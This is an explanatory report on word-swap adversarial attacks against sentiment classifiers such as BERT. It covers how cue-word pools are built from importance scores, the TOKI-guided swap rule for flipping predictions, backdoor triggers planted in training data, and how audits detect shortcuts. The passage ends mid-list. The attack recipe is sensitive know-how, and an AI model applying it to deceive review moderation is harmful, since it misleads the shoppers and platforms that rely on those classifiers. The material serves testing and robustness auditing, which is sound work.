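# Word-swap attacks on the spurious cue words of sentiment classifiers

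## What the attack does and the terms needed to follow it

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text, usually as positive or negative. Companies use these models to sort more reviews than their staff could read. A word-swap attack changes a few words of a text so that the classifier labels it differently, though a person would still give it the original label. Some of these attacks work because classifiers can give a lot of weight to words that have nothing to do with sentiment.

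Lam and colleagues gave an example of this weakness in 2024, when they introduced TOKI, a method that automatically checks whether a text classifier's predictions rest on sensible words. In their example, a classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks, labelled an Amazon review negative. The words that contributed most to the label were "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which expresses a complaint. Removing some of them flipped the prediction to positive, and inserting three of them into a positive review flipped that review's prediction to negative.

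Inserting three of the four words also flipped the classifier's prediction on a second review, so at least part of their effect does not depend on anything peculiar to the first. This evidence comes from only two reviews and one classifier. Deleting "the" from a sentence or inserting "through" into one tends to leave text that looks damaged. Swapping one word for another can also flip the prediction while leaving text that still reads like a review.

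### Scores, cue words and keywords

A classifier computes a *class probability* for each class, which is a number between 0 and 1. These probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest. With two classes, a prediction flips when the probability of the predicted class falls below one half. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) reprints an example from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A classifier had labelled a scathing film review negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although the new version still reads as clearly negative.

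A *cue word* is a word that moves the prediction strongly, whatever it means. To find cue words one needs an *importance score*, a number for how much one word contributes to one prediction. The easiest way to get one is to delete the word and look at what happens to the class probability. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, do this in their attack TextFooler. Leaving aside the case where the deletion itself flips the prediction, their score for a word $w$ in a text $X$ with label $Y$ is

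$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $F_Y$ is the probability of class $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.78 with the word and 0.60 without it, the word scores 0.18.

An importance score applies to one word in one text. "Through" might score 0.18 in one review and 0 in the next. To treat it as a cue word for the negative class in general, an attacker has to score it in many texts and average the results. The resulting list of cue words for one class, each with its average importance score, is called a *word pool*.

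TOKI then sorts cue words by meaning. A *keyword* is a cue word whose meaning is related to the class it supports, such as "boring" for negative. A *non-keyword* is a cue word whose meaning is unrelated to that class, such as "through" for negative. The two can have identical importance scores, so the scores alone cannot distinguish them. Jin and colleagues use "keywords" more broadly, for influential words of any meaning, which this report calls cue words.

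### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The same division is easy to see in a much simpler classifier. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) starts with a logistic regression on movie reviews, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The words with large positive weights include "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, has a larger negative weight than "failure".

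The link between "seagal" and the negative class is a *spurious correlation*: it holds in the training data but is no reason for the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, put the statistical half of this into a formula. An attribute $a$ of a text and a label $y$ form a spurious pair if

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

in the training data, that is, if knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. Taken alone, the condition is too wide for sentiment, because "boring" satisfies it as well as "seagal" does. Someone has to add the judgement that the word is no reason for the label, and word counts can't supply it.

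Ravuru and Srivastava also distinguish a correlation in the data from a model's use of it. Their example is from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a standard dataset for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this alone doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word. Testing that requires changing the text and seeing whether the prediction changes, as the removals and insertions in the Amazon case do.

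When they ran such a test on sentiment, they found no reliance. They took word features that correlated strongly with the label in two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and had a language model rewrite texts to remove a feature while keeping the label valid. None of the 5 testable features on SST-2 or the 8 on IMDB significantly affected a BERT classifier's predictions; the average shifts in probability were about 0.003 and 0.007. This is weak evidence against the Amazon example, because the researchers say the features were largely sentiment words. If a rewrite removes "boring" but keeps the review negative, some other complaint must remain, and a classifier that responds to complaints will hardly change its prediction. The result may not hold for words like "through", which express no sentiment. The test also covered only one model from one training run.

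In *shortcut learning*, a model picks up such links and learns a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the spurious correlations are absent or reversed. For example, a rule that counts "spielberg" as praise works well as long as reviewers keep liking Spielberg's films.

"Non-keyword" and "spurious" don't always describe the same words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares "Titanic" with "not". The film's title goes with positive reviews because both have a common source, for instance a search engine that returns favourable reviews of famous films. Changing the title would not change the sentiment. "Not" has no positive or negative meaning of its own either, so sorting words by meaning could well class it as a non-keyword, but it affects the label directly, and human readers need it too. If an attacker swaps out "not", the sentiment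 changes, and the classifier should change its prediction.

An *adversarial example* is a text altered so that the classifier's prediction changes but a human would still give it the original label. Jin and colleagues write the conditions as $F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X)$ and $\text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$, where $\text{Sim}$ is a similarity score that a program computes and $\epsilon$ is a minimum that the attacker sets. The change in prediction is easy to check, but the similarity score is only a substitute for human judgement. They list unchanged human judgement as a separate requirement, along with similar meaning and fluent language.

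### The rule for the swap

An attacker can't simply try everything. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out that a text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. For a review of 20 words with 20 substitutes each, that comes to about $3 \times 10^{26}$. Their own attack, A2T, therefore ranks the words by importance and replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms. The TOKI-guided attack follows the same procedure but chooses the replacements differently, according to whether the word to be replaced is related to the predicted class:

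- If the word is related to the predicted class, it gives way to a similar but weak keyword of the same class.
- If the word is unrelated to the predicted class, it gives way to a similar non-keyword to which the model gives high importance for another class.

Take a negative review that contains both "boring" and "seagal". Under the first case "boring" might become "tedious", provided the classifier happens to give "tedious" little weight. The complaint stays in the text and most of its effect on the prediction goes. Under the second, "seagal" might become "spielberg". Here the swap removes a push towards negative and adds a push towards positive, so it can do more work. In a classifier that adds up word weights, replacing a weight of −1 with one of −0.2 moves the total by 0.8, while replacing −1 with +1 moves it by 2. (These numbers are invented, and BERT doesn't add up fixed weights, but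 the asymmetry is the reason to want non-keywords from another class.)

The second swap also changes who the review is about, although the reviewer's opinion stays the same. Whether the result counts as the same text depends on how strictly one reads "similar".

The attack replaces a word that carries the sentiment only with another word that carries the same sentiment. A shorter description of the attack, that it replaces keywords with non-keywords from other classes, wrongly combines the word from the first case with the replacement from the second. Anyone who followed it literally would build a worse attack, which could turn "a boring film" into "an animated film". The prediction may well flip, but the complaint is gone, so a human reader might change the label too. When someone reports a high success rate for this kind of attack, it's worth finding out which version they ran.

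Older attacks do not divide words by meaning in this way. In the film review from Alzantot and colleagues, changing "terrible" to "horrific" resembles the first case and changing "kids" to "youngsters" resembles the second, but that attack selected replacements only by whether they were near neighbours of the original word, suited the context and moved the prediction. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, does not replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because swapping them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. This precaution is sensible, and it means that TextFooler could not have replaced "the" in the Amazon review.

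### What an attacker needs, and who would bother

To build word pools, the attacker needs a large set of texts similar to the classifier's training texts, and importance scores for the words in them. A2T ranks the words of the text under attack using gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as a word's internal representation changes. Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters, and an attack with that kind of access is called a *white-box* attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and calls attacks with partial knowledge gray-box.

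In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. TextFooler works this way, using predictions and confidence scores, but it needs many queries. Against a BERT classifier, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries per review for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. The attack is even harder when a service returns only labels, because deleting a word then reveals nothing unless the label changes. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting texts on the real target. Non-keywords seem well suited to this approach because two classifiers trained on similar reviews could learn the same accidental correlations.

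A non-targeted attack tries to make the classifier predict any wrong class, while a targeted attack tries to make it predict a particular one. For a positive-or-negative classifier, these are the same because there is only one wrong class. With more classes, such as star ratings, the second case of the rule doesn't specify which other class the non-keyword should come from.

Huq and Pervin have in mind an attacker who wants to distort recommendations for products, films or restaurants. A seller might post fake reviews of a rival's product that shoppers and moderators read as praise but the shop's classifier counts as complaints. This could happen, but posting fake complaints would be much easier, and the attack helps only where both people and software check the reviews. The limited evidence from real evasion points to cruder methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers went through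 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimisation.

A tester is the more likely user, because someone who owns the classifier already has its parameters and training texts and wants to know how badly it could fail. NIST gives assessing this worst case as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and Yoo and Qi designed A2T to produce examples for training more robust models.

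A word-swap attack is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger. A backdoor attacker slips altered examples into the training data, such as reviews that contain an odd word and are labeled "positive", and later adds that word to any text they want classified as positive. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the texts the finished model receives. A word-swap attacker changes only the texts the model receives, and uses triggers that ordinary training left behind by accident. A company could therefore check every training review for tampering, find none, and still have a classifier with "through" in the pool for the negative class.

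## Measuring how much each word counts in a prediction

Deciding whether "through" belongs in the pool for the negative class requires scoring the words of many reviews. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, which introduced TOKI, Lam and colleagues score words in three ways: deleting a word, taking a gradient, and fitting a simple model to altered copies of the text.

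The choice of method matters because the methods can disagree badly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of a film review that mentions "eastwood". For the same prediction by a BERT classifier, one common method scores this word highest in the review, two others score it lowest, and a fourth puts it in the middle.

### Deleting the word

The deletion score in TextFooler has a second part, which applies when the deletion changes the predicted class from $Y$ to some other class $\bar Y$. The score is then

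$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big)$$

that is, what the old class lost plus what the new class gained.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative (the numbers here are invented). Removing "slow" lowers that probability to 0.86, so "slow" scores 0.04. Removing "through" lowers it to 0.40 and flips the label to positive, so the score also includes the rise in the positive probability: (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00.

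The extra term makes the score jump when a deletion flips the label. A deletion that left the probability at 0.51 would score 0.39, and one that left it at 0.49 would score 0.82. With two classes, this jump can't change the order of the words within a review, because the words that flip the label already have the largest drops. But it distorts an average over many reviews, so the plain drop is better for building a word pool. Lam and colleagues use the plain drop, which would be 0.50 for "through".

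Deletion takes one prediction for the full text and one for each word removed, or 21 for a 20-word review. TextFooler makes 166 queries for such a review, so most of them test replacements.

The classifier may still rely on complaints even though "slow" has a low score. If the review also says "rough patch" and "give up", those complaints can keep the prediction the same when "slow" is deleted. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) notes that scores from leaving out one word at a time assume linearity, meaning that each word contributes separately. Reviewers tend to complain more than once, so deletion may well understate the influence of keywords more than that of a word like "through", which has no substitute elsewhere in the review.

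Deleting words also damages the text, so some of the drop in probability may come from broken grammar. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), erasing or masking important words often gave Google's Gemma model input unlike normal text, while replacing them with words from a text generator did not.

### Taking the gradient

A gradient score records how sensitive the model's error is to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, or a piece of a longer word, inside the model. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, write the score of word $k$ as

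$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j \in S_k} \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \ell(X) \right\rVert_2$$

where $S_k$ is the set of pieces that make up the word, $e_j$ is the embedding of piece $j$, and $\ell(X)$ is the model's error measured against the class it predicted. The double bars stand for the length of the gradient.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model score every word, however long the text is. This requires either white-box access to the model, as in A2T, or a substitute model.

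The length of a gradient is never negative, so this score shows that a word matters but not which class it supports. That is enough to decide which word to attack first, but it is a problem for word pools, because a word that pushes towards positive could score highly in a negative review and enter the negative pool. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a score with a sign. A further variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at many steps between a blank input and the real one, because a single gradient can be close to zero when the model fits its data well.

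All these variants start from tiny changes, but no English word is a tiny change away from "through". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to gradients because they measure sensitivity to local changes smaller than the ones people make. It also objects to deletion and masking because they produce unnatural input.

### Fitting a local model to altered copies

LIME, a method from 2016, makes many copies of a text with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the quantity that LIME minimises as

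$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - v \cdot z_i'\big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is a copy, $z_i'$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which words remain in it, $f(z_i)$ is the classifier's probability for the class, and $\pi(z_i)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted weights $v$ are the importance scores, which can be positive or negative.

Because some copies lack both "slow" and "give up", LIME can detect an effect that deleting one word at a time would miss. It also works without access to the model's internals. But its copies are even more broken than a text missing one word, and the scores depend on which copies the program drew and how quickly the weighting falls off with distance.

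It is also slow. Lam and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text. The times below are for building TOKI's keyword lists on a laptop. Most of that time was spent scoring the words.

| Score | Access needed | Work per text of $n$ words | 2,158 mental-health posts | 2,364 hate-speech posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Class probabilities | $n+1$ predictions | 8.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Gradient | Model parameters | One forward and one backward pass | 39 minutes | 1.5 hours |
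| LIME | Class probabilities | 5,000 predictions | 55 hours | 98 hours |

TOKI's verdicts agreed best with human judgement when it used LIME, which is some return on the extra days.

### From many texts to one number

To build a pool for the negative class, Lam and colleagues take the training texts that the classifier correctly labels negative and list the top-scoring words of each. The figure for a word $w$ is then its average score:

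$$\bar s_w = \frac{\text{sum of } w\text{'s scores in the lists that contain it}}{\text{number of lists that contain it}}$$

The denominator excludes texts in which the word appeared but didn't make the list. Suppose "through" occurs in ten negative reviews, scores 0.30 and 0.10 in two of them, and scores too low to be listed in the other eight. Its average is 0.20, but it would be 0.04 if the other eight counted as zeros. A rare word that made one list with a score of 0.40 would rank above "through" under either average, based on a single review. So it's worth storing, next to each average, how many lists include the word and how many texts contain it.

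Combining a word's scores across sentences also discards context. The word "funny" may support a negative prediction in "not funny" and work against one in "the only funny scene". The two scores can cancel to nearly zero, even though the word affected both predictions. Similarly, "through" gets a single score even if the classifier has learned to treat "got through it" and "all the way through" differently.

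Lam and colleagues leave out wrong predictions because the reasoning behind them may be meaningless. This removes some of the best evidence that a classifier relies on shortcuts, such as a favourable review it labels negative because of the word "through".

### Whether the scores find a planted shortcut

Nobody knows the true importance of a word in an ordinary classifier, so there is nothing to check an importance score against. Bastings and colleagues addressed this by adding known shortcuts to two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and a dataset of toxic comments. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of its own texts and inserted made-up tokens into the copies. These tokens determined the label, regardless of what the text said. In the simplest version, one token meant class 0 and another meant class 1. In two harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on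 their order.

They then checked that the models had learned to use the planted tokens. On test texts where only those tokens predicted the label, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. A good scoring method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest for the models trained on the mixed data. The table shows the planted tokens' share of the top places on the two film-review datasets. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

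| Score | BERT, one token (SST-2 / IMDB) | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token (SST-2 / IMDB) | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.71–0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

In these results, choosing the important words is not trivial even for someone who can inspect the gradients, although Jin and colleagues say it is. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding sharply lowers the score for BERT but raises it with two tokens on the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length also lowers BERT's score sharply, to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME is steadier, provided it has enough copies. For BERT on IMDB reviews, it found 0.44 of the ordered pairs with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000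 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing words with an "unknown word" token worked better on average than deleting them.

The study didn't test deletion scores, and each result comes from one training run. The planted tokens were also unusually easy targets because they never occurred in real reviews and always indicated the correct label.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested cue words closer to "seagal". They inserted real actors' names into IMDB reviews so that one name was associated with positive reviews and another with negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, as the classifier. With the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the name associated with negative reviews to positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. Adding the other name to negative reviews cut accuracy from 70% to 33%. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when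 a name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched their sentiment only 80% of the time.

They then tested whether importance scores could distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same position. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which traces the label back through the parts of the model that produce it, ranked the names as well as LIME did and left a wider gap between their scores, using one pass instead of LIME's 3,000. The result is encouraging for LIME, but the researchers already knew they were looking for a name.

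Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know about the spurious signal. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the classifier that relied on a planted signal, people who hadn't heard about the signal gave a median rating of 3 with any of the explanation methods and 4 with none. People who knew what to look for gave a median of 2, but only with a method that tests for a concept the user names.

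The false alarms are more worrying for an audit. On hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient-type explanations with a map that marked only the hospital tag. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and still 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may detect signals nobody has named in advance. A stray word is probably also easier to notice in a list than a blur in a photograph, but neither point removes the false alarms.

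In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found evidence of something similar in text. They scored how much each word counted in the predictions of seven language models, kept the top fifth, and checked whether those words preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. When they deleted the remaining words, the top-scoring words beat the random sets less than half the time in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method. Most of these failures came from gradient-based scores, which tended to favour function words at the start of a sentence. For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the gradient method picked out "a" and "movie".

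This error is especially serious in a search for non-keywords, because a pool with "a" near the top looks like the discovery of a shortcut. In the four cases of this kind that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the words the gradient ranked highest never beat a random set. The near-perfect gradient results for BERT don't contradict this, since the four cases involved different models with no planted tokens. For the same reason, the BERT results can't be assumed to hold for such models.

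Checking whether the scores look sensible doesn't show whether they are faithful. Mihaila and colleagues judge their improved LIME, in which a language model fills the gaps, by how well it agrees with the words that people marked as important. A faithful score for a classifier that relied on "through" would do badly on that measure. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between agreement with human markings and their own measure of faithfulness.

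### Choosing a score for an audit

For word pools, LIME with at least 1,000 copies per text seems the best default. Its scores are signed, and it found single planted tokens in both types of model that Bastings and colleagues tested. Gradient length is the better choice for ranking the words of one text in a BERT classifier. Deletion suits short texts and low query limits, and it is a useful check on any word the other methods identify.

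Some warning signs are cheap to look for:

- The same function words top the pools of every class.
- The ranking changes when LIME draws a new set of copies.
- A word scores high when the tester deletes it but low when the tester puts a neutral word in its place. Basu and Chakraborty found that switching between deletion and replacement could move a result by 44 percentage points.
- The top-scoring words do no better than random words from the same texts.

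An auditor who can retrain the classifier can run a stronger check by planting a token linked to one class in the training data and testing whether the chosen scoring method gives it a high score. The auditor can also do the opposite and retrain with "through" removed from the data. If the word still scores high in a model that never saw it linked to a class, the scoring method is wrong.

Ravuru and Srivastava also use a screening test that needs no importance scores. For "through", it would compare how often the classifier wrongly labels positive reviews as negative when the word is present and when it is absent. A higher rate with the word present suggests that the word contributes to the errors, though the reviews might differ in other ways, such as length. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore follow the screening with their rewriting test. On natural language inference, it confirmed 9 of 10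 suspected features for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data. An attacker who builds a word pool on a substitute model could therefore find that many of the words have no effect on the real target.

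## Separating words that express the class from words that merely correlate with it

A high importance score doesn't show that a word expresses the class. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions IMDB film reviews in which "and" correlates more strongly with the positive class than "excellent" does. A person can see which of these words is praise, but a program needs another way to tell. TOKI compares the meaning of a word with the meaning of the class, while other methods test how replacing the word affects the label or the prediction.

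### How TOKI sorts a word pool

TOKI takes the word pool for one class, built from training texts that the classifier labels correctly, and uses general-purpose language models to turn each word into an embedding. The embeddings therefore don't depend on what the classifier has learned. TOKI measures how close two words are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

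The sorting has three steps:

1. TOKI groups the words by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every word on its own and keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. Lam and colleagues set the cut-off distance at 0.3.
2. It averages the embeddings in each cluster and compares the average with the embedding of the class name, such as "negative".
3. If the similarity reaches a threshold, every word in the cluster becomes a keyword. The rest of the pool becomes the list of non-keywords.

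In symbols, with $W_c$ for the pool of class $c$, $C_i$ for a cluster, $\bar C_i$ for its average embedding and $\theta$ for the threshold:

$$K_c = \bigcup_i \{\,C_i : \text{sim}(\bar C_i, c) \geq \theta\,\}, \qquad F_c = W_c \setminus K_c$$

$K_c$ holds the keywords and $F_c$ the non-keywords.

The clusters are meant to include words that relate to the class only through another word. Lam and colleagues give the example of "extension", which has no obvious connection to "computer" but a strong one to "file". In a pool for the negative class, "sluggish" might be too far from "negative" to qualify alone, but could qualify through a cluster with "slow" and "tedious".

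To set $\theta$, they took the 1,000 most common English words and looked up their synonyms, which gave about 32,000 pairs of related words. They added 32,000 random pairs as examples of unrelated words. A binary search then found the similarity at which precision and recall balance for both kinds of pair. Each embedding method needs its own threshold, because a similarity of 0.4 can mean different things in different methods.

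Lam and colleagues define "related" words to include not only synonyms but also associations, such as "penguin" and "Antarctica", and opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". Opposites are awkward for sentiment because if a noisy score put "excellent" in the pool for the negative class, its closeness to "negative" could make it a keyword there.

No single embedding method is reliable enough, so TOKI sorts the pool with six of them (NNLM, GloVe, Swivel, FastText, USE and BERT) and takes a vote on each word. Six votes can split evenly, so a reimplementation needs a rule for ties.

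The non-keywords are the words left over after the keywords are picked out. They include words like "through", but also any word of praise or complaint that the embeddings did not link to the class name. The attack inserts non-keywords from another class, so if "masterpiece" ended up among the positive non-keywords, it could be added to a negative review and change the review's meaning.

### From sorted words to a verdict

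TOKI's original purpose was to judge predictions, and its published evaluation tests that use. For a new text, it scores the words and finds the most similar pool word for each. If that pool word is a keyword, the new word counts as related to the class, with $r(w_i) = 1$; otherwise $r(w_i) = 0$. The prediction passes as "trustworthy" if

$$\sum_i s_i\, r(w_i) \;\geq\; \sum_i s_i\,\big(1 - r(w_i)\big)$$

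where $s_i$ is the importance score of word $w_i$. Again, the six embedding methods vote on whether each word is related.

A prediction can be judged trustworthy even when the text contains shortcuts. Suppose the top words of a negative review are "through" (0.20), "back" (0.15), "slow" (0.12) and "rough" (0.08). The related words, "slow" and "rough", add up to 0.20 and the unrelated ones to 0.35, so the prediction is judged untrustworthy. If "slow" scored 0.30 instead, the related words would add up to 0.38 and the prediction would be judged trustworthy. But "through" and "back" would still have the same scores, and an attacker could still use them.

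### The test against human labels

Lam and colleagues compared TOKI's verdicts with human-derived labels for 8,086 correct predictions. One alternative to TOKI was to trust any prediction the classifier made with at least 0.9 confidence. Another was a version of TOKI that skips the keyword lists and compares each word directly with the class name.

Most of the predictions were trustworthy, so the methods were scored by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, $\sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}$, which counts both groups equally. Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that a method identifies, and specificity is the share of untrustworthy ones that it identifies. A method that trusts every prediction has zero specificity and therefore scores zero.

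| Texts | Predictions | Untrustworthy | TOKI with LIME | Model confidence | No keyword lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 47 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Mental-health posts | 1,945 | 739 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 304 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 45 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Six further datasets, labelled by the researchers | 245 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

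For the software issues, the published geometric means of the two alternatives are 0.312 and 0.007. These don't match the sensitivities and specificities printed beside them, which give the 0.44 and 0.07 in the table.

TOKI clearly performs best on every set. Its geometric means drop with other importance scores, to 0.61 to 0.73 with deletion and 0.55 to 0.60 with gradients, on the three sets where Lam and colleagues tried them. TOKI also depends heavily on its keyword lists. Without them, it recognised only 1.4% of the trustworthy predictions on hate speech, because few of the words that rightly mark a post as hateful are close to the name of the class.

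The study's abstract makes a stronger claim, that TOKI achieves "142% higher accuracy" than the confidence baseline. The results can't support this, because the baseline's lowest accuracy is 0.615, and a 142% increase would raise it to 1.49, above the maximum of 1. The largest relative gain in the published table is 46%, on hate speech.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because calling every prediction trustworthy scores at least as well as TOKI does. On the researchers' own set of 245 predictions, both score 0.922. On the software issues, TOKI scores 0.958 and trusting every prediction would score 0.980.

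The set of 245 also contains only 19 untrustworthy predictions. TOKI caught 14 of them, a specificity of 0.737 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.88. It also flagged 14 trustworthy predictions, so half of its 28 warnings were false alarms. On the software issues, only about 28% of the warnings were right. An auditor can treat an "untrustworthy" verdict as a reason to look at the text, but not as a finding in itself.

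There are other reasons for caution. About two thirds of the labels are indirect. For the mental-health and hate-speech posts, people had marked the words that justified the correct class, and Lam and colleagues called a prediction trustworthy if at least half of the classifier's top words were among them. They also chose the clustering distance of 0.3 and the confidence cut-off by how well they worked on these same datasets. Choosing the distance this way probably improved the results only a little, since the best values lay between 0.2 and 0.4.

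There is little evidence for sentiment classifiers. At most 603 of the 8,086 predictions come from sets that include reviews, and those sets also contain newsgroup posts and news articles. The test also measures how well TOKI judges whole predictions, not how well it sorts individual words. TOKI could sort many words wrongly and still judge the predictions correctly, but those errors would matter for the attack because it uses the words one at a time.

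### The predecessor that used only class names

TOKI grew out of TOWER, which was introduced in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024). TOWER uses five embedding methods to compare each influential word directly with the class name, and can return "undefined" when the similarity is close to the threshold.

To choose among TOWER's 96 settings without human labels, Cho and colleagues trained about 1,600 simple models on increasingly noisy data and picked the setting under which the models' measured trustworthiness fell fastest. One type of noise that worked especially well gave each class its own random sentence, added to the end of that class's training texts, which amounts to planting a shortcut. For decision trees on newsgroup posts, the share of trustworthy verdicts fell by about 43 percentage points as the share of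 texts with the added sentence rose from zero to 100%.

TOWER then failed on ordinary models. Cho and colleagues asked people to judge 328 predictions by the words that influenced them, and 293 were rated trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undefined. TOWER correctly labelled only 40% of the trustworthy predictions and 48% of the untrustworthy ones. Only 14% of the predictions it labelled untrustworthy had been rated so, compared with about 6% if predictions were flagged at random. Success with planted shortcuts may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect the ones a model learns by itself. Much of the evidence for importance scores also comes from planted shortcuts.

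Cho and colleagues suspect that class names like "positive" are too general to compare words with. Their errors support this only weakly, because the three review datasets that use the names "positive" and "negative" supplied 51% of the clear errors they examined (32 of 63) but also 46% of the predictions (151 of 328). The gain that TOKI gets from keyword lists is better evidence for the idea.

### Comparing sentences that differ in one word

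In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta avoid class names. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. An ideal test would replace the word in many sentences and have people label the results. That takes too much work, so Wang and Culotta approximate it with pairs of existing sentences.

For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, they remove $w$ and keep up to five words on either side. They represent this context with BERT and search for the most similar context in a sentence without $w$, called $s^*$. The estimated effect of the word, over the $N$ sentences that contain it, is

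$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s \,:\, w \in s} \big(y_s - y_{s^*}\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one.

For example, a positive sentence with "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", so the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. A positive sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive one with "kevin" in place of "spielberg", so that pair contributes 0. If most pairs for "spielberg" contribute 0, the name is probably spurious.

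The label belongs to the whole sentence, though, while the match covers only about ten words, so the "rare" sentence may be negative because of something that comes later. Such mismatches should average out for a common word but not for one with only a handful of matches. Wang and Culotta attribute many of their errors to words that appear too few times.

They therefore don't rely on $\tau_w$ alone. They train a second model, a word classifier, on a few hundred words that people have labelled spurious or genuine. Its inputs include the effect, the similarity of the matches and the word's weight in the original sentiment classifier. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches influenced the result more than the effect did, with a coefficient of 1.3 against 0.8.

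Wang and Culotta report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the word classifier rates a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.78 for film reviews, 0.66 for Kindle book reviews, 0.82 for toxic comments and 0.69 for toxic tweets. These results are respectable because every word on the lists already correlated strongly with a class, but at 0.66 the classifier still misorders about one random pair in three. Training it on one dataset and using it on another gave 0.70 to 0.74, so an auditor might be able to reuse labelled words from an earlier job.

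To see what such sorting is worth, they removed the suspect words from the sentiment classifier's vocabulary, starting with the most suspicious. The classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, so removing a word removes its influence completely. They measured performance separately on two groups of test sentences:

- In the minority group, the spurious word misleads the classifier, as in a negative sentence with "spielberg". Performance here rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews.
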